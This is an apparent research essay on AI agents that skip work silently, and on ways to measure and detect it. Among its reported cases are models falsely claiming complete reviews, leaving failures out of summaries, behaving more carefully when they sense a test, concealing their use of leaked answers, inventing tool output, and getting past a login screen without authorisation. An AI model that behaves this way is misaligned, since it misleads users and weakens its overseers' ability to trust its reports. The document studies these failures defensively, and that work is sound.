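| Online shopping | 6.93% | 23.57% | 16,741 | 8,764 |
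| Crafting game | 55.00% | 87.00% | 19,587 | 7,328 |
| Grid navigation | 60.81% | 84.36% | 19,162 | 6,643 |
| Simulated science | 2.47% | 18.45% | 17,052 | 9,643 |

Another comparison in the paper gives the trained agent's web search score as 26.56%. The original model had no training on these tasks, so the large gains in success don't show that omission makes agents more capable. But on all five tasks, the agent had higher success and used fewer tokens than the same model trained with two other methods to shorten its reasoning.

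This agent uses fewer tokens on its own notes and on old results, but it gets no reward for doing so if the task fails. That condition guards against harmful omissions only if the grader checks the whole task.

### When a shorter output costs more

Removing the wrong text can increase total token use. In experiments by Ning and colleagues, a fixed rule that hid old tool results lowered the success rate on web search from 17.75% to 12.76% and raised token use by about 7%.

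*How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports the same effect in GitHub's coding agent, Copilot. GitHub tested RTK, a program that shortens the output of commands before the agent reads it. When the missing text mattered, the agent sometimes reopened the original output or ran the command again, which added a turn to the run. With RTK, tasks used more tokens and took longer on average, although the agent completed about as many. GitHub limits this finding to its own harness and workloads.

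GitHub then tried shortening only some kinds of output. An early version also compressed the list of changes to a file, and agents kept opening the original to find what was missing. The released version leaves source code and similar output unchanged and shortens only repetitive text, such as progress messages from installing or building software. The agent can still open the full original but very rarely did so in tests. Average cost fell slightly, with no measurable loss of quality.

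Removing the line numbers that the harness added to every file the agent read was an even safer saving. It cut average daily cost per user by about 3%, and the agent lost no information it needed because the editing tools no longer used the numbers.

GitHub had Copilot shorten a set of instructions by about half. The new version turned cautious advice about running agents in parallel into a strict rule, so agents that could have worked at the same time ran one after another. GitHub didn't catch the change in its first tests and found it only in an experiment with users.

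The expected-loss rule therefore has to use the net saving over the whole job. An agent that saves 5 cents by leaving out a file and then spends 20 cents searching for what the file contained has lost money, even if the file has no hidden flaw.

### Omissions in clinical summaries

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how much omissions matter, because doctors can judge what a missing sentence might do to a patient. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from 25 consultation transcripts under each of 18 sets of conditions, which gave 450 notes. Two clinicians checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

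Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the reviewers marked 1,712 (3.45%) as clinically relevant but missing from the note. They classed 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, and the rest as minor. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problems.

The notes averaged about 3.8 omissions each, of which 0.6 were major. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that notes written by people average four. A summary has to leave things out, so they don't treat every omission as a failure, and they say the best omission rate depends on the context and the reader.

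The reviewers also found 191 sentences in the notes that the transcripts did not support, and classed 84 as major. An invented sentence was more likely to be major than an omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major invented sentences. Readers can see and question an invented sentence, but they may have no reason to suspect an omission.

The same software may also repeat an omission across many patients. On the researchers' severity scale, an error that could cause one death is major, and one that could cause several is catastrophic. Repeatedly leaving out drug allergies, for example, could therefore be far more dangerous than one doctor's lapse.

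These results don't link the omissions to saving tokens. Asgari and colleagues didn't vary a token budget or a length penalty. Their prompts asked for "ultra-concise" notes, which could have encouraged omissions, but major omissions fell from 24 to 10 between two prompts that both asked for this. The better prompt also asked for detail and told the model to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. In another test, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 when the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, even though this added work.

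In a different series of tests, the researchers improved the prompts until major omissions across 25 notes fell from 61 to zero. That is encouraging, but they were improving their own product on the same 25 consultations, using a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how current models would perform on other patients.

Other clinical research reports mixed results. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 hospital visits. Both models left out relevant information, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, omission rates for stroke patients averaged 38.5% with a single model and 24.5% with several agents working together. The tasks and ways of counting differ too much to compare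 these rates with the 3.45% above.

Few researchers connect omissions to harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a method for assessing these risks in generated clinical text. It adapts failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by likelihood and severity. The method is similar to the expected-loss rule but uses medical judgement instead of a price.

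### Security, data, legal and safety work

The following examples are invented to show where an omission would do damage. They are not evidence about how often agents skip this work or whether they skip it to save tokens.

An attacker needs only one serious flaw, so a security review that covers 95% of the files may leave a company almost as exposed as before. An agent can safely skip an exact copy of a file it has already read. Skipping a file because its name suggests the code is only for testing is much riskier, since an attacker may be looking for an old test page with access to the live database.

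When a company moves a million records from an old database to a new one, a simple count will show if 200 are missing, but not if an agent copied 200 dates in the wrong format. If the agent checks only a random sample of 1,000 records, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none of those 200. The errors are easy to fix while the company still has the old database, but they may be permanent once the company deletes it.

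In legal document review, lawyers search large collections of documents for anything that affects a case or a business deal. Missing the fifth email that makes the same point usually does little harm, but sending the other side a confidential letter between lawyer and client may do a lot, since the recipient can't unlearn what it says.

Suppose an agent has to check 200 contracts for unusual terms. An ordinary program finds that 190 of them match the company's standard contract word for word. The agent can skip those and read the other ten. If it instead reads ten of the standard contracts and assumes the rest are similar, it saves as many tokens but misses every unusual term.

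**AI safety research.** Suppose a company asks an agent to read 10,000 transcripts from a new model and report any attempt to deceive users, and three of the transcripts contain such an attempt. If the agent reads only 2,000 at random, it has about a 51% chance of missing all three. If it then reports that it found nothing in 10,000 transcripts, the company may treat this as evidence that the model is safe to release.

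The harm here is hard to estimate because it depends on what the model does after release. Researchers may also build later work on the false result. They could have done so with Opus 4.8's wrong account of where a set of transcripts came from if the researcher hadn't asked a colleague. A search reported as incomplete would do less damage, because the company would know that 8,000 transcripts remained to be searched.

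### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining. Anthropic contrasts this with "deceptively sandbagging", which it defines as intentionally giving a worse response while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

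That definition requires intent, which is hard to establish in most of the recorded cases. But Anthropic also asks Claude to make clear any way it falls short, and a false claim of a complete review violates that standard regardless of why the review was incomplete.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to follow the instructions of users and developers unless a request is of a kind that calls for refusal or a safer response. To reduce the harm from errors, it also asks models to express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. Applied to partial work, these principles favour finishing the job or disclosing what was left out. For example, someone deciding whether to release a program needs to know if the agent has not read some of its files.

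OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the company's broad goals on their own. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't cut a user's task short to save OpenAI money unless it has been told to economise.

Skipping part of a review and saying so can meet Anthropic's standard and still be a bad decision under the expected-loss rule. Disclosure helps because it returns the decision to the user, who usually knows better than the agent how much harm a missed flaw would do.

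These documents guide how the companies train their models, but other parts of a product can work against them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic added a hidden intervention to Claude Fable for queries about developing advanced language models. Forethought argues that the intervention steered Claude away from the constitution's standard of being open when it helps only in part. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the system so that Fable visibly hands such queries to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects them. When a user receives worse work without notice, the cause may therefore be the provider's choice, even if the model has learned to be open.

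### Whether a drive to stop makes AI safer

When Greenblatt published his observations of early stopping, one reader replied that the tendency probably made people safer because, all else being equal, a system that stops early is less dangerous than one that keeps going. The reader argued that developers should therefore not hurry to train the tendency away. The reader also took it as a sign that AI systems may naturally become "satisficers", which stop when a result is good enough, rather than "maximisers", which pursue a goal without limit.

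The argument has some force. Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that gather resources or resist being switched off in order to achieve more of a goal. Greenblatt himself suggests that length penalties might lead some models to seek shutdown instead of avoiding it.

But he doesn't agree that the tendency makes AI safer. He thinks early stopping in its current form adds little risk by itself. He is more concerned that a training process that produces an unwanted drive to stop may also produce other, much more dangerous drives. He also thinks early stopping does slightly more harm on tasks that are hard to check. Safety research includes many such tasks, so a model that stops early may be less useful for making later models safe.

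A drive to stop would protect people only if it also applied when an agent was doing something harmful. Greenblatt expects the drive to depend on the situation, with a bias towards continuing where more work would have earned a model enough extra reward in training to outweigh the length penalty. Reports about Opus 4.5 also suggest that the drive is unreliable. Greenblatt saw the model stop early on large jobs, but a colleague told him that it had changed a software library's main code without asking when it found that the library lacked a feature.

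The two sides also disagree less about false reports than about stopping. A limit on how long an agent works could make it easier to control, and developers can set one openly in the harness. An agent that stops and falsely claims to have finished misleads its supervisors about what it has done, which makes it harder to control.

### Cantrill's argument that models do too much

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill makes almost the opposite complaint to Greenblatt's. In his essay *The peril of laziness lost*, which Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that language models "inherently lack the virtue of laziness". People have limited time, so they look for simple designs that will save them work later. A model has no need to save itself work, according to Cantrill, so it keeps adding code that makes systems larger without making them better.

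Evidence suggests that agents often use more tokens than they need, and many of the steps that GitHub and Xu et al. removed turned out to be unnecessary. A model that wrote less code could leave its users with a better program.

His claim that a model loses nothing by doing more work is too strong for models trained with a length penalty, and it can't explain the recorded cases in which agents left out code or skipped files. But the penalty counts only the tokens in the run, not the hours a developer may later spend understanding and repairing the code, so it gives the model no reason to save the developer's time.

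Skipping work can also lead an agent to produce too much. Suppose the developer who wants every caller of `get_price` to specify a currency gives the job to an agent that avoids reading all 12 places. It adds a second function, `get_price_with_currency`, and leaves the old one and its callers unchanged. The program is now longer, and none of the 12 callers specifies a currency. Cantrill would consider the new function needless code, and a reviewer checking the assigned changes would find all 12 missing.

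## Testing models for shallow checking and incomplete reports

To measure skipped checks before a release, developers need tasks in which they already know what a careful agent would find. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports four such tests of diligence. It says early models left out important information because they hadn't noticed it, but recent models increasingly notice it and still leave it out. Anthropic therefore thinks these failures may be problems of alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers and users want) rather than ability.

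### The four tests of Claude Opus 4.8

In the flawed-data test, the model has to analyse a dataset in which a few values are faulty. It either gets a small codebase or writes its own. The existing code handles the faulty values badly, for example by counting a broken measurement as 0 instead of dropping it. If ten sensors read 20 degrees and two others have failed, this code gives an average of 16.7. The model passes if it notices the problem and fixes it before reporting the number.

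When models failed, they had usually noticed that the code was questionable but reported the code's result anyway. Opus 4.5 did this especially often. Opus 4.8 was the first model with a perfect score, which means it never reported a false number.

One test measures whether a model discloses problems when it summarises coding work. The researchers start with a transcript of a coding job that partly failed, for example because some tests don't pass, a requested feature is missing, or the agent made a design decision without the user's approval. They give the model this transcript as its own history and ask it to summarise the work, either as a status report or as a description of the change for reviewers. In some versions they first congratulate the model on a great job, but they never ask whether anything went wrong. Because they ask only for a summary, the model can't go back and finish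 the job instead.

Opus 4.8 left out the important failures in 3.7% of transcripts, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. By these percentages, the drop is more than sevenfold, though Anthropic calls it fivefold.

Of the four tests, this one comes closest to testing for silent skipping, but it begins after the work has gone wrong. A model could pass it every time and still skip as many items as before, because the test doesn't include any items to skip.

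Anthropic wrote small codebases that mislead anyone who guesses from names, to test for what it calls lazy investigation. In one, a function silently caps a value it receives, and the model has to work out what happens when another function calls it. Suppose `set_timeout` caps timeouts at 30 seconds, and another part of the program calls it with 60. An agent that reads only the call will answer 60, while one that also opens the file containing `set_timeout` will find the correct answer, 30. Opus 4.8 answered every problem correctly, while the next-best model, Opus 4.7, got 25% wrong.

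The misleading code causes an agent that skips files to give wrong answers, so a grader can detect the shortcut without inspecting the trace. But this works only when the skipped file changes the answer. In a real review, most of the files an agent skips may contain nothing important, and its report will look the same whether or not it read them.

The last test measures overconfidence about a command-line tool that the model didn't see in training. In one version, the model has no way to look up the right command and should admit that it doesn't know. In the other, the user quotes a teammate's subtly wrong example, and the model should check it with the tools provided instead of confirming it. Opus 4.8 scored almost perfectly on both versions, and Anthropic reports an improvement of more than tenfold over Opus 4.7. Only the version with the teammate's example measures skipped work, because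 a model without tools has no way to check.

### What short tests can miss

Anthropic describes all four as relatively simple "toy" tests. They are also fairly short, which makes them less useful for predicting behaviour in long contexts, where Claude is most likely to fail in these ways. The summary test is also limited because the model didn't write the transcripts, and many real sessions in which models hide failures are longer. Anthropic still considers the improvement on that test genuine.

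Using transcripts from elsewhere could make the test easier to pass. When an agent skips a file itself, its history may contain its stated reason for doing so, which may lead it to decide that the gap isn't worth mentioning. An agent that reads about a failure in work it didn't do has no such excuse. The published results don't show how much this matters.

A model with a perfect score may also still fail often enough to cause serious problems in a long job. If a model passes 100 out of 100 problems, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all. An agent with a 3% chance of wrongly skipping each item would skip at least one in 91% of jobs with 80 items.

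The sessions Anthropic published from its internal use of Opus 4.8 are less favourable to the model than the tests. They include the three-day job in which it never checked the billing figures. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi observes that most of the failures in these sessions look like lying, laziness, shortcuts or dropped tasks. Anthropic selected the sessions because they went wrong, so they don't contradict the test scores, but they show that a model with a perfect score on short investigations can skip an easy check in a long one.

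Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic for the results. The main honesty claim in the launch announcement is a fourfold improvement in how the model handles defects it might otherwise pass over. ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8* raises this problem with the claim, since Anthropic's own alignment team produced the figure and nobody outside the company can rerun the procedure.

### Whether the model is careful only when tested

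A model could score well because it has learned to be thorough wherever someone might check, and it might put less effort into work that nobody grades. A graded test would not reveal this. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) makes the related criticism that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 reasoning about graders, then reassured readers with tests that were not built to catch gaming of the training process. Claude Mythos Preview's review of the draft contained much the same objection.

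Anthropic answers that the model's outward behaviour still improved, and it believes the diligence tests differ significantly from anything the model saw in training. This is a good reply to the suspicion that the model learned to satisfy particular graders, but it doesn't address the possibility that the model recognises when it is being tested and takes more care then.

Another experiment in the same system card gives that possibility some support. The researchers identified three patterns in the model's internal activity, associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They weakened each pattern while the model worked through 200 simulated scenarios. The model mentioned less often that it might be in a test. It also deceived users more and left out important information more often.

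In the scenarios where behaviour worsened most, the model often identified a relevant concern in its reasoning but ignored it or didn't mention it in its answer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

The evidence has weaknesses. Weakening unrelated patterns, such as one about a train arriving at or leaving a station, generally had smaller effects in the same direction. All the interventions lowered the quality of the model's output, so some omissions may have come from general confusion. The researchers also used an earlier version of Opus 4.8 and chose scenarios in which the model was somewhat more likely to mention testing.

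The size of the effect in real work depends on whether the model can distinguish a test from a real job. Anthropic compared its simulated coding sessions with real ones from its staff, using the same internal patterns. About 30% of the simulated sessions modelled on real work produced a signal no stronger than the median real session's. If the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds, the share would have been about 50%. Simulations that didn't involve Claude Code produced much stronger signals.

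### Results for later models

Anthropic changed or dropped most of the diligence tests in the system cards that followed, so few results allow a direct comparison:

| Test | Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | No false numbers reported | Every flaw identified | Not listed |
| Coding summaries | Failures left out in 3.7% | Not listed | Not listed |
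| Misleading code | No wrong answers | Different test with the same name | Not listed |
| Unfamiliar tool | Near-perfect | Near-perfect on a changed version | Not listed |

The flawed-data test is the only one on which Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 in much the same setting. Both models had perfect results, as did Claude Mythos 5, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

In the changed version of the tool test, a teammate supplies a command that wouldn't have worked, and the model should read the documentation before running something similar. Opus 5 did better on this test than all earlier models. But when answering factual questions from memory, it gave somewhat more wrong answers than Opus 4.8, as well as more right ones. A model can therefore learn to check a command's syntax and still be overconfident elsewhere.

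The new test of "lazy investigation" asks the model to find out why a computing job is failing. The evidence is confusing, and a hasty agent might take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time. But the right decision in every problem is to take no action, so an agent that investigated nothing and did nothing could pass. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, noting that Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant to act, without being more thorough.

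#### The behavioural audit

Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one model invents situations and plays the user, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. One related score measures failure to disclose "bad or lazy behavior" in the tested model's tool use, and another measures false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified.

After about 3,200 investigations of each model, Anthropic found that Opus 5 misled users about as often as Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, or less often. Opus 5 showed large improvements in disclosing lazy behaviour and mentioning important facts, but it sometimes confessed to problems in a dramatic or distracting way. In the later audit, with about 4,100 investigations per model, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed work less often than previous models.

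These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They don't measure how likely an agent is to skip work in a particular job, because they average over every situation in the audit, including many in which the model had no long list of items to skip.

Anthropic also lists possible blind spots in the audit. The audit includes few very long runs and simulates compaction only to a limited extent. When it tests teams of agents, the investigating model plays the other agents, which may not be realistic. The audit is therefore weakest at testing long runs, lost history and reports passed between subagents, which are all suspected causes of skipped work and may be where the problem is worst.

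Despite the general improvement, when a coding task's files happened to contain leaked answers, Opus 5 was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use them without telling the user. Mythos 5.1's rate was similar to that of previous models. Copying an answer skips the work of finding it, so Opus 5 can score well on disclosing lazy behaviour in one set of tests and still conceal a shortcut in another.

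#### An undisclosed double count

A model can leave a flaw unreported outside a test designed to catch it. An early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that one receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count the receipt twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

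Anthropic examined the run with the same kind of tool that had found unspoken awareness of graders in Opus 4.8. When the model made its plan, the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity included "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. The descriptions may be inaccurate, and the released model may behave differently. But this is close to what the critics fear. The model noticed the error, as it would need to in the flawed-data test, and then apparently took less care because it expected nobody to penalise it.

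The missing note would have been about one sentence long, so leaving it out saved very few tokens. The example is therefore better evidence that the model was anticipating a grader than that it was economising.

#### False reports during training

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also measured how often models misreported their own work during training. An AI classifier flagged episodes in which the final report contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6. More recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%, and Mythos 5.1 was at 0.18%.

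The trend is encouraging, and this is one of the fairer comparisons across models because they all had the same tasks and the same judge. The absolute rates are probably too low, because Anthropic set the classifier to flag only clear cases. A report that doesn't mention an unread file may not contradict anything, so the classifier could miss it.

In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests, about 36% of runs contained an explicit overclaim, roughly 200 times the rate Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. The figures are compatible because Anthropic's covers a broad mixture of training tasks, whereas an agent reviewing a large set of files can easily leave something unread and claim otherwise. A single rate of false reporting therefore means little without a description of the task. Someone who plans to use an agent for file reviews should give more weight to tests on file reviews.

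### Impossible tasks and missing tools

Developers can also test for false claims of completion by giving a model a job it can't do. Because the correct report is known in advance, the grader doesn't have to judge how much of the work the model completed. OpenAI used this method to train and test Codex.

Anthropic has a similar test of 500 prompts that ask Claude to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it the tools to do so. The model fails if it invents the output and leads the user to believe that it used a tool. Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models tested. Anthropic originally built the set from prompts that Opus 4.6 had failed, so Opus 4.6 scores worse than it would on randomly selected prompts.

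Sometimes a model invents output even when its internal activity contains a sign of the problem. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that wasn't there. The model made up a description and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the image was missing, but a pattern associated with missing attachments was active while it reasoned. Anthropic interprets cases like this as knowing dishonesty, though not necessarily for any strategic purpose.

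Agents given an impossible task may break rules to complete it rather than falsely claim success. Anthropic gave Claude models tasks on a simulated computer that displayed a login screen, without supplying a password. The models could have stopped and reported the missing password, but every model tested tried to guess it or find a way past the login in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 took more extreme measures in about 20% of runs. A small share of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded such guesses, and Anthropic has since removed those tasks from future training.

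The login test would be a misleading measure of laziness, since the agents did more work than they should have. Impossible tasks in general are good for measuring honesty but poor for studying how agents economise, because they contain no work to skip.

### An experiment to isolate a resource motive

None of Anthropic's four diligence tests varies the token budget. They can show that a model skipped a check or hid a failure, but a model that skips work to save tokens would get the same score as one that reads carelessly.

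An experiment could test whether the stated budget causes shallow checking by changing only that budget in the prompt and keeping the model, harness, task, context window and effort setting the same. Suppose an agent has to review 40 files of 2,000 tokens each. If its prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and it opens one file per pass, a full review takes 41 passes and about 2 million tokens of reading, including the text it rereads. Researchers could tell half the agents that they have 4 million tokens and the other half that they have 40 million. Both budgets are large enough for the full review, and the harness can enforce both limits so that neither figure is false.

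The budget has to be large enough for the agent to read every file, or the agent would be right to leave some out. The instructions should also say that the user wants every file read and that the budget is sufficient, because an agent might otherwise take a small budget as a hint that the user wants a quick look.

The sentence about the budget should be identical in both groups except for the number. If only one group were given a budget, any difference between them might come from the extra sentence. A third group with no stated budget would show how the agents normally behave.

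For each run, the researchers would use the trace to count the files the agent left unread, and then check how many of those its report disclosed. An invented result shows why they need both counts:

| Stated budget | Files left unread, out of 40 | Unread files disclosed | Unread files not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 million tokens | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Here the smaller budget makes agents skip more than twice as many files, but it also gives them an acceptable excuse, so they disclose most of the files they skipped. A researcher who counted only undisclosed skips would conclude that the smaller budget made the agents more reliable.

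One decision to stop early can leave dozens of files unread, so the files in a single run are not independent observations and the experiment would need many runs. If 68% of reviews with the larger budget were incomplete, roughly the share Smyth and colleagues found, about 300 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 78% at the 5% significance level.

If agents with the smaller budget left more files unread, the stated budget would be the cause, but the result wouldn't show whether the agents were saving money or trying not to run out of tokens. To find out, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the same generous limit for every agent and vary the stated price of a token. Changing the price should not affect agents that were only trying to stay within the limit.

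Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. A model that had learned brevity from a length penalty might skip just as many files with 40 million tokens as with 4 million. To test for this, researchers would need versions of the same model trained with and without the penalty, which usually only the developer can produce. The agents in both groups might also recognise that they were being tested and read more carefully than usual, so the files and instructions should resemble real work as closely as possible.

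Published experiments have covered parts of this design. Cognition varied the apparent size of the context window but published no counts, and Ramp Labs stated a budget but never varied it. Smyth and colleagues counted unread files and disclosures separately but did not state a budget. To test the cause, they would only need to add a sentence stating the budget and run each file review with at least two different figures.

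## Finding and preventing silent skips in a running workflow

Unlike the developers of a test, a team that uses agents for daily work usually doesn't know what a careful agent would find. It has to judge the work from the agent's report and any saved traces.

An agent's closing report is poor evidence by itself that the work was done. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handled long simulated cases on behalf of patients. Of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

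Reading an agent's report carefully can't make up for a missing trace of its tool calls. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave older models such as GPT-4o instructions about how to do a job, such as opening each file individually, and recorded their tool calls. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the instructions. Language models acting as auditors recognised only 40%. Shin argues from information theory that nobody can tell from text alone whether a model followed such instructions. That is too strong when a report quotes a particular line, because a reader can look the line up, but a bare claim to have read 80 files gives the reader nothing to check.

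### Comparing the report with a fixed list

For a job like the 80-file review that Russell described, a team could use this procedure:

1. Before the run, an ordinary program lists the 80 files, with the number of lines in each and a checksum (a short code computed from the contents, which identical files share). The team keeps the list where the agent can't change it.
2. The team decides what evidence each item needs. For a review, this might be every line of the file in the tool results. For a code change, it might be an edit and a passing test.
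3. The harness saves the whole trace, including the traces of any subagents.
4. After the run, the program searches the trace for the required evidence and marks each item complete, partial or untouched.
5. The agent gives a status for every item on the same list, and the program compares the two.
6. The harness sends unfinished items back to an agent, and a person looks at every item where the report and the trace disagree.

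The list of files to review has to exist before the run, because an agent that writes the list as it works can omit a file from it as easily as it can skip that file in the review.

Suppose an agent reports that it read all 80 files, but the trace contains every line of only 68, some lines of six and nothing from the other six. Coverage is 85%, and the agent's claim is wrong about 12 files. If instead the trace shows that a subagent read a file the main agent lists as unread, the subagent's findings may never have reached the final report.

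This check needs no model, so it uses no tokens, but the team has to store the traces and write a rule for each kind of job.

### Opened, read in full and confirmed

The program should search the tool results for a file's text, because a command that names the file may have failed or returned only the first part. One agent tested by Smyth and colleagues reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the model never received the contents of 85 of the files.

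Their program ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing when it looks for a line unique to one file, and it counts text that arrived through a search or from a subagent. It can't measure a file with no unique line, such as an exact copy, so a team needs the checksums for such files.

One such line is enough, so the program shows only that the agent opened the file. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. In one review of 240 proofs, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 and said it had read them all, but it had received only 57% of the lines. Counting every opened file as done raises coverage in the invented example above from 85% to 92.5%, because it includes the six partly read files.

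Reading in full is better evidence, but an agent can still miss a flaw in text it has read. The agent reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when it had received every line needed to identify the defect, and 1.8% of the time when any of those lines were missing.

To investigate the misses, Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly, which left nothing to object to. The researchers suggest, but don't claim to have established, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given. A trace can't show this, because the model did receive the whole proof. A trace also can't show whether the agent still had a file's text when it wrote its report, since compaction may have removed the text.

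The strongest evidence that an agent checked a file is a flaw it reported at a specific line and that a person or a test then confirmed. A file with no flaws gives the team nothing to confirm, so for most files the best the team can do is require the agent to read the whole file.

### Rechecking a sample

If a program can't compute coverage, for instance because nobody saved the trace of a subagent, someone can recheck a random sample of the items. Suppose the agent skipped *s* of *N* items and the team rechecks *n*. The chance of catching at least one skip is

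1 − C(*N* − *s*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. The fraction is the chance that every rechecked item is one the agent really did. For 80 files, the formula gives:

| Files skipped | 10 rechecked | 20 rechecked | 40 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 42% | 69% | 94% |
| 10 | 76% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 69 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

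Rechecking ten files would almost certainly have exposed the agent that opened only 11 of 80. If the agent had skipped only four files, the same check would probably have missed all four. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the four, the team would have to recheck 42 files, more than half of the 80.

The formula assumes that a recheck always reveals a skip. Someone who rereads a file looking for missed flaws will notice a skip only if the file contains a flaw, so the real chance of finding a skip may be far lower. To find a few skipped files, a team needs to check the trace for every item or plant errors in many files. It can reserve sampling for things a program can't judge, such as whether the agent understood a file it had read.

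### Planted errors

A team can add known flaws to a copy of the material and see whether the agent reports them. This tests whether the agent paid attention to the material as well as whether it read it, and it doesn't require a trace of the agent's actions.

A planted defect is useful only if a careful agent would find it. Smyth and colleagues recorded the exact lines needed to identify each defect. They checked that a model could find the defect in isolation and that it reported nothing after they repaired the defect. If the evidence was spread over several files, the model also had to report nothing when any of those files was missing.

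An agent that reports a planted flaw has almost certainly read it. A miss is weaker evidence that the agent skipped something. The researchers' detection rates suggest that in about four out of five misses, the agent hadn't seen all the necessary lines. In the rest, it had seen them all and still missed the flaw.

Planting a few flaws at random is no better than sampling at finding small omissions. If the team plants flaws in ten of 80 files and the agent skips four files, the chance that at least one skipped file contains a flaw is again 42%. To do better, the team has to plant flaws in most of the files, or in those that agents are likely to skip, such as long files and the last ones on the list.

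Someone must design each flaw, test it and keep it secret. The team must also make sure that nobody releases the altered copy. The effort may be worthwhile for a weekly review, but for a one-off job, checking the trace is usually less work.

### Running the job twice

Two agents that don't see each other's work may skip different items. If each skips 12 of 80 files at random, they will have only about two skipped files in common (80 × 0.15² = 1.8). Differences between their findings then show which files to check.

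The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both runs missed. Suppose one run finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. If the runs are independent, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains.

But two runs of the same model often aren't independent. If both stop shortly before the end of the list, their results agree closely and the estimate comes out too low. Xu and colleagues saw paired agents make the same mistake, and they warn that agreement is weak evidence when agents share a misconception or a shortcut. Giving the second agent the list in reverse order helps with early stopping, and using a different model may help with shared misconceptions.

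A full rerun doubles the bill, so it makes most sense where the expected loss from a missed flaw is high.

### A second model reading the trace

Having a second model read the trace uses far fewer tokens, because it reads the text once instead of on every pass. It could also notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for.

A model judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question it is given. In a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, o1 found 77% of the failures that experts had identified. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reported much worse results in 2026, when five models tried to find false claims of success in customer-service runs. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges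 tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success.

In the paper, a simple classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

That second comparison is unfair to the judge because the paper's precision figures imply that nearly half of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. A judge that flagged a tenth of those runs would find only about a fifth of the false successes, even if every flag were correct. Still, only 58% of the best judge's flags were correct, and flags chosen at random would have been correct nearly half the time. The judges were also older models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

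Half of the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% level were false alarms, and it works poorly in a new field until someone labels 50 to 100 examples of each kind. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the classifier and the judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. For high-stakes work, the paper recommends checking the state of the system directly.

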